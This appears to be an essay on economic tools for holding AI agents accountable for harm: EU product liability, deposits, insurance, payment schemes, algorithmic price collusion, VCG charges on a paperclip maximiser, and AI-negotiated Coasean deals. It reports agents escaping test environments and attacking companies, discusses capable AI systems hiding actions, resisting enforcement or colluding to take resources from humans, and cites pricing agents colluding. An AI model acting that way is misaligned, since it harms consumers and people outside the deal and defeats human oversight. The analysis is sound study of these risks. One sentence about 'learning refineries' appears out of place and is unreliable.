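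According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, consumers in the European Union have had rights to compensation for defective products since 1985, and lawmakers updated the rules in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the update into national law. Software now counts as a product, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), and a company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. If a defect injures someone, causes psychological harm or destroys non-professional data, the company is liable even if it was not at fault, and it can't avoid this liability by contract.

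These rules do not cover financial losses. D's loss of 8 is lost profit, so D would have no claim. D might also struggle to show a defect, because U did exactly what its owner trained it to do. ActuIA adds that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the loss if it loses money.

The Commission published a second EU proposal, specifically on AI liability, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026, while centre-right members said that the existing AI Act was enough. Safety rules such as those in the AI Act set a standard, but a company that meets the standard pays nothing under them for the harm it still does. Liability can make the company pay for that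 harm.

One Green member wants a new law to cover development and testing as well. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, August 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction. The incidents caused no reported damage. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the legislator Brando Benifei discuss how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system.

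### Deposits and insurance

Liability has little effect if U's owner has no money. A deposit solves this, because the owner pays it in advance and gets it back if nothing goes wrong. At q = 36%, it would have to be about 22. A smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement on a blockchain, could hold the money and release it automatically. Chan and colleagues note that such programs need a reliable digital source for any fact about the physical world. D would therefore need a sensor in the river that both sides trusted.

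Insurance ties up less money. Suppose U's owner buys a policy that pays the penalty of 22 whenever a court imposes it. The insurer expects to pay 0.36 × 22, or about 8, for each round of Fast. If it can tell Fast from Clean, it can charge 8 more for Fast, and the premium works like Pigou's tax. Otherwise it charges the same for both, and U runs Fast. The insurer therefore needs to observe U closely. One source of data, suggested by Chan and colleagues, is how often an agent's overseers reject what it tries to do.

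Insurers are only starting to work out how to cover AI. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, explains that policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims. The broker Lockton expects that insurers may price transactions differently when agents make them without effective human checks, according to Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*.

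From January 2027, Cowbell, an American insurer, will sell a separate policy for businesses that use AI agents. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists triggers such as an agent exceeding its authority or getting stuck in a loop that runs up charges. Much of the cover is for the business's own losses, which it already has a reason to avoid. The policy may also pay other people's claims for injury, property damage or discrimination, and some fines where the law allows. Fines that the insurer pays don't deter the business unless its premium then rises.

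### When promised payments weaken the payer

A payment scheme also needs a payer that can afford it. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, September 2026) tested this with seven language models in three simulated financial systems. In the first, fifteen depositors decide over twelve rounds whether to withdraw their money from a bank. If many do, the bank has to sell assets at a discount, so each withdrawal harms the depositors who stay. In the second, eight creditors decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower. In the third, a project needs fourteen units of funding, and each of fifteen investors can pledge one.

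The researchers compared three remedies. In two of them, the bank, borrower or founder could ask agents to commit to staying or pledging, either in return for compensation or without payment. In the third, the agents organised a coalition themselves. The table shows how often each system succeeded, out of 35 runs.

| Remedy | Bank survives | Borrower pays its debts | Project launches |
|---|---|---|---|
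| None | 23% | 17% | 77% |
| Paid commitments | 54% | 51% | 97% |
| Unpaid commitments | 71% | 63% | 86% |
| Coalitions | 74% | 57% | 86% |

Compensation was due only if the system succeeded, so no cash left the bank early. But the promise counted as a debt as soon as a depositor accepted it. For example, a bank with assets of 105 and deposits of 100 would become insolvent if it promised 6 in compensation. The simulated banks made few offers, and depositors committed an average of 8.9 units, compared with 11.9 in coalitions. Across the three systems, the agents who received offers gained a lot on average, while the payer was no better off than with no remedy.

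Fu and colleagues conclude that stability doesn't have to depend on payments. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of payment, because agents in the unpaid schemes also knew more about how much others had committed and could leave after giving notice. The scheme with payments launched the most projects, but they started hardly any sooner than with no remedy, and total welfare was lower than in the unpaid schemes. D's promise to pay U 3 every round for years is also a large debt, which could make D's other creditors nervous.

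### Harm to people outside the deal

A contract can harm a third party even when both parties to it honour it. Suppose U can also choose Divert, which pipes its waste past D to another river and costs a third firm (E) 8.

| U's action | U's reward | D's reward | E's reward | U and D together | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | −8 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Clean | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
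| Divert | 4 | 0 | −8 | 4 | −4 |

Without a contract, U runs Fast. With one, D can pay U between 1 and 8 to choose Divert, and both are better off, but social welfare falls from −3 to −4. The proof by Christoffersen and colleagues that contracts maximise welfare doesn't apply here, because E never had a chance to refuse. Chan and colleagues expect the outsiders to include people who are less able to use the new tools for cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which summarises its 2025 study of risks from many interacting AI systems, lists collusion as one of the three main ways such systems fail.

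Price collusion is the best-studied example. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had Q-learners repeatedly set prices for competing products. The learners couldn't communicate, and each tried to maximise only its own profit. Two learners typically ended up with profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and four learners still reached 56%. When the researchers forced one of the two learners to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

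In the main version of their model, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. The demand formula implies that full collusion would raise the sellers' joint profit by 0.23 per potential customer and cost customers 0.39. Part of the customers' loss goes to the sellers, but some people stop buying, so social welfare falls by 0.16.

Later studies found signs of the same problem outside this model. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby, and where two stations competed, only if both had adopted the software. Fish and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 also settled on high prices, and that small changes in their instructions affected how high the prices were. The learning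 refineries that bought permits cheaply did something similar as buyers. Competition law generally requires proof of an agreement, which is hard to find if the learners never exchanged a message.

A platform can make collusion less profitable by changing its rules. Brero and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, trained a reinforcement learner to use sellers' prices to decide which of them a shopping site shows to buyers. A seller that charges too much can lose its place on the page. The platform tried out rules while simulated sellers learned to respond, and it found some that kept customers' welfare high. These rules also worked with sellers whose costs differed from those in training.

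This leaves enforcement to the platform, which may not want to do it. In Calvano and colleagues' model, the sellers' total revenue is about 1% higher under full collusion than under competition, so a site that takes a small percentage of each sale has no financial reason to stop collusion.

### Charging a paperclip maximiser

In a well-known thought experiment, a very capable AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Ng and colleagues argue that a market in social harm could stop it. Each extra paperclip would earn the system less reward and, as resources ran out, harm the other agents more. Eventually, their combined loss would exceed its gain, and a VCG mechanism would choose the action that stops production.

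Suppose the system converts land one plot at a time. It gains 10/n from the nth plot, and everyone else together loses n. The mechanism approves the first three plots, because even on the third the system gains 3.3 and the others lose 3. It rejects the fourth, because the system would gain 2.5 and the others would lose 4.

This result depends on the system gaining less from each additional plot. A true paperclip maximiser values the thousandth paperclip as much as the first. If every plot is worth 10 to it, the mechanism approves nine. If every plot is worth a million, the mechanism approves nearly a million, and this is still the welfare optimum it calculates, because it uses honest reports without adjusting them. Only the bill could then restrain the system. The charge for the nth plot is n, so with 20 to spend the system could afford five plots. If it were good at earning money, it could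 afford many more.

Ng and colleagues also say they assume that the agents are roughly equal in power. If one superintelligent system's interests outweighed everyone else's, it would stop only when it wanted to. They add that a small lead could grow into dominance, and that preventing this would take extra measures, such as allocating some resources by lottery.

Even comparable power may not protect people. Several powerful systems with different goals would get in one another's way, as Ng and colleagues expect, but they could also agree to divide the resources among themselves, which would leave humans in E's position.

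Enforcement is the weakest part of the argument. Ng and colleagues concede that nothing could make such agents obey the mechanism unless they operate on platforms built for it. A system that could hide its actions or resist the collector would have a q near zero, and no penalty would then be large enough. Market charges could still help govern capable agents that somebody already controls. Ng and colleagues present these charges as a complement to work on individual systems' goals, and say no single control is likely to be enough.

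### Can cheap negotiation make Coase practical?

Coase's theorem assumes that bargaining costs nothing, and AI agents could bring the cost much closer to zero. Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that agents that know what their users want could settle many disputes that people now leave to uniform rules because bargaining takes too much effort. Governments would still define rights and enforce the deals. Shahidi and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts. But they warn that agents could also flood markets with messages and make prices harder to compare, and they leave the overall effect on welfare open.

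The saving could determine whether a deal is worthwhile. Suppose D is a town of 10,000 households that each lose 0.0008 from Fast, for the same total of 8. Switching U to Clean gains 5 overall. If each household loses 0.01 in time and trouble by negotiating, the total loss is 100 and no deal is worthwhile. If an AI agent negotiates instead and the loss per household falls to 0.0001, the total is 1 and a gain of 4 remains.

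Each household would still do better by letting the others pay. Chan and colleagues suggest assurance contracts, which collect money only if enough people pledge. In most runs of Fu and colleagues' simulation, language models launched projects under such contracts. But only investors who had pledged received a reward, whereas a household that pays nothing gets the same clean river as its neighbours.

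Easier communication doesn't make anyone more honest, either. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem holds even when bargaining has no transaction costs. Tomašev and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs that would let an agent show it can afford a purchase without revealing its budget. Such proofs protect privacy, but they can't show how much a household minds the pollution.

One party's agent may also be more capable than another's. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources. They acknowledge that better agents might still bid more skilfully, and that people without agents would need some other protection.

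Krier's argument is strongest when a few identifiable parties bargain over harm they can measure, for example when two companies' agents share a server. The town is a much harder case, and easy negotiation can leave it worse off, because a firm that never planned to pollute could send each of the 10,000 households a demand for payment at almost no cost.
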